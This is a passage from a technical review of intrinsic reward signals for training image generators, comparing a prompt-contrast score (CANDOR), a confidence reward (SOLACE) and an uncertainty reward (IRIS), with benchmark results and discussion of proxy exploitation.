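If an image is twice as hard to denoise for reasons unrelated to the prompt, both errors double and $D$ stays the same. Suppose a plain image that ignores the prompt has an error of 0.10 with the prompt and 0.11 without it, and a detailed image that follows the prompt has errors of 0.30 and 0.36. The plain image has the higher confidence, 2.30 against 1.20, but the detailed one has the higher $D$, 0.18 against 0.10.

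Lee and colleagues relate $D$ to $\log p(x_0\mid c)-\log p(x_0)$, which equals $\log p(c\mid x_0)-\log p(c)$. Since $\log p(c)$ is the same for every image in a group, $D$ is meant to capture the same quantity as the prompt-probability rewards, but it is computed with the generator instead of a vision-language model. This relation only motivates $D$, because the difference between two likelihood bounds may not be close to the difference between the likelihoods.

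The signal is much weaker in practice than in the example. On a fixed set of images from the original generator, that generator's errors were on average only about 2% larger without the prompt. The prompt made the most difference at high noise levels. At the lowest noise level tested, $D$ picked the better image in only 51% to 52% of pairs, and leaving out the two lowest levels raised its overall accuracy to 62% and 65%. This is consistent with images forming from coarse to fine.

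### Training on the contrast

Lee and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on $D$ with the settings reported for SOLACE. They also tested SOLACE's public model and ran their own training with the confidence reward:

| Generator | GenEval | Text rendering | PickScore | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.687 | 0.626 | 22.37 | 0.91 |
| SOLACE, public model | 0.692 | 0.626 | 22.36 | 0.86 |
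| Confidence reward, retrained | 0.474 | 0.446 | – | – |
| CANDOR | 0.706 | 0.704 | 22.56 | 1.09 |

The public SOLACE model shows none of the improvement in text rendering that Kim and Cho reported, and almost none on GenEval. The retrained version is far worse than the untrained generator, and its GenEval images are visibly simpler, with an average file size of 213 KiB instead of 334 KiB. This is expected from the pair tests. If the settings of the two confidence-trained models match, the models should resemble each other, so some unreported detail probably keeps the public model from collapsing.

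CANDOR's gain in text rendering is substantial. Its GenEval gain of 1.9 points is small for a test with 2,212 images, where the standard error of a difference would be about 1.4 points if the images were independent. Stronger guidance achieves a similar GenEval gain without training. The untrained model reached 0.690 on GenEval at a guidance scale of 9, though its text rendering did not exceed 0.644 at any scale. Lee and colleagues trained one base model with one random seed, and their comparisons rely on automatic scores.

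CANDOR did less damage than SOLACE when used to continue training the generator optimised for PickScore. GenEval fell only from 0.75 to 0.74, and PickScore rose from 23.47 to 23.55. So an intrinsic reward can be added after an external one without undoing its gains, but there is no sign in this experiment that it repairs reward hacking.

$D$ is still a proxy and could be exploited. For example, a generator could raise it by getting worse at predicting images without a prompt. Lee and colleagues checked for this on fixed images and found that the unprompted errors had fallen slightly, but they didn't rule out every exploit. Training on $D$ increased the average file size by 11% to 12%, so the images became more complex. Even before training, the score misranked about four pairs in ten. If those mistakes favour a particular kind of image, training will reinforce that bias. Like any reward for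 single images, $D$ doesn't encourage variety. Measuring both errors takes 80 network calls per image.

### Rewarding uncertainty in autoregressive generators

Work on autoregressive generators reached nearly the opposite conclusion from SOLACE. Chen, Ban and colleagues (2026), in *IRIS*, trained Janus-Pro to be less certain about its tokens. They define certainty as the KL divergence from a uniform distribution $U$ to the model's probabilities for the next token, and reward its negative:

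$$r_{\text{IRIS}}=-\sum_j \mathrm{KL}\big(U\,\Vert\,p_\theta(\cdot\mid c,o_{<j})\big)$$

Here $o_{<j}$ stands for the tokens before position $j$. With four possible tokens, equal probabilities give a certainty of zero, while probabilities of 97%, 1%, 1% and 1% give 2.08. Chen and colleagues chose to reward uncertainty after noticing that very certain models made plain, uniform pictures, and that training on external rewards reduced certainty about image tokens. The model writes a description of the scene before drawing it, and IRIS rewards uncertainty in both steps. The descriptions became longer and more vivid during training.

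The CANDOR analysis offers a simple explanation for the contrast with SOLACE. If confidence mostly measures simplicity, rewarding it gives plainer images and penalising it gives busier ones. People often like detail, so penalising confidence may make images look better, but it doesn't directly reward agreement with the prompt.

On the WISE benchmark, IRIS raised the realism of the one-billion-parameter Janus-Pro from 0.355 to 0.492 and its agreement with the prompt from 0.242 to 0.318. From the same starting point, HPS combined with ArtifactReward improved realism more and agreement with the prompt slightly less. The seven-billion-parameter model improved in aesthetics (0.553 to 0.621) and realism (0.547 to 0.571), but its agreement with the prompt fell from 0.434 to 0.421.

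IRIS also depends on optimising its reward only weakly. When Chen and colleagues maximised this reward directly by gradient descent, the model produced meaningless images after a few hundred steps, because random tokens are the most uncertain output. GRPO avoided this in their 800-step runs by choosing among images the model could already make.
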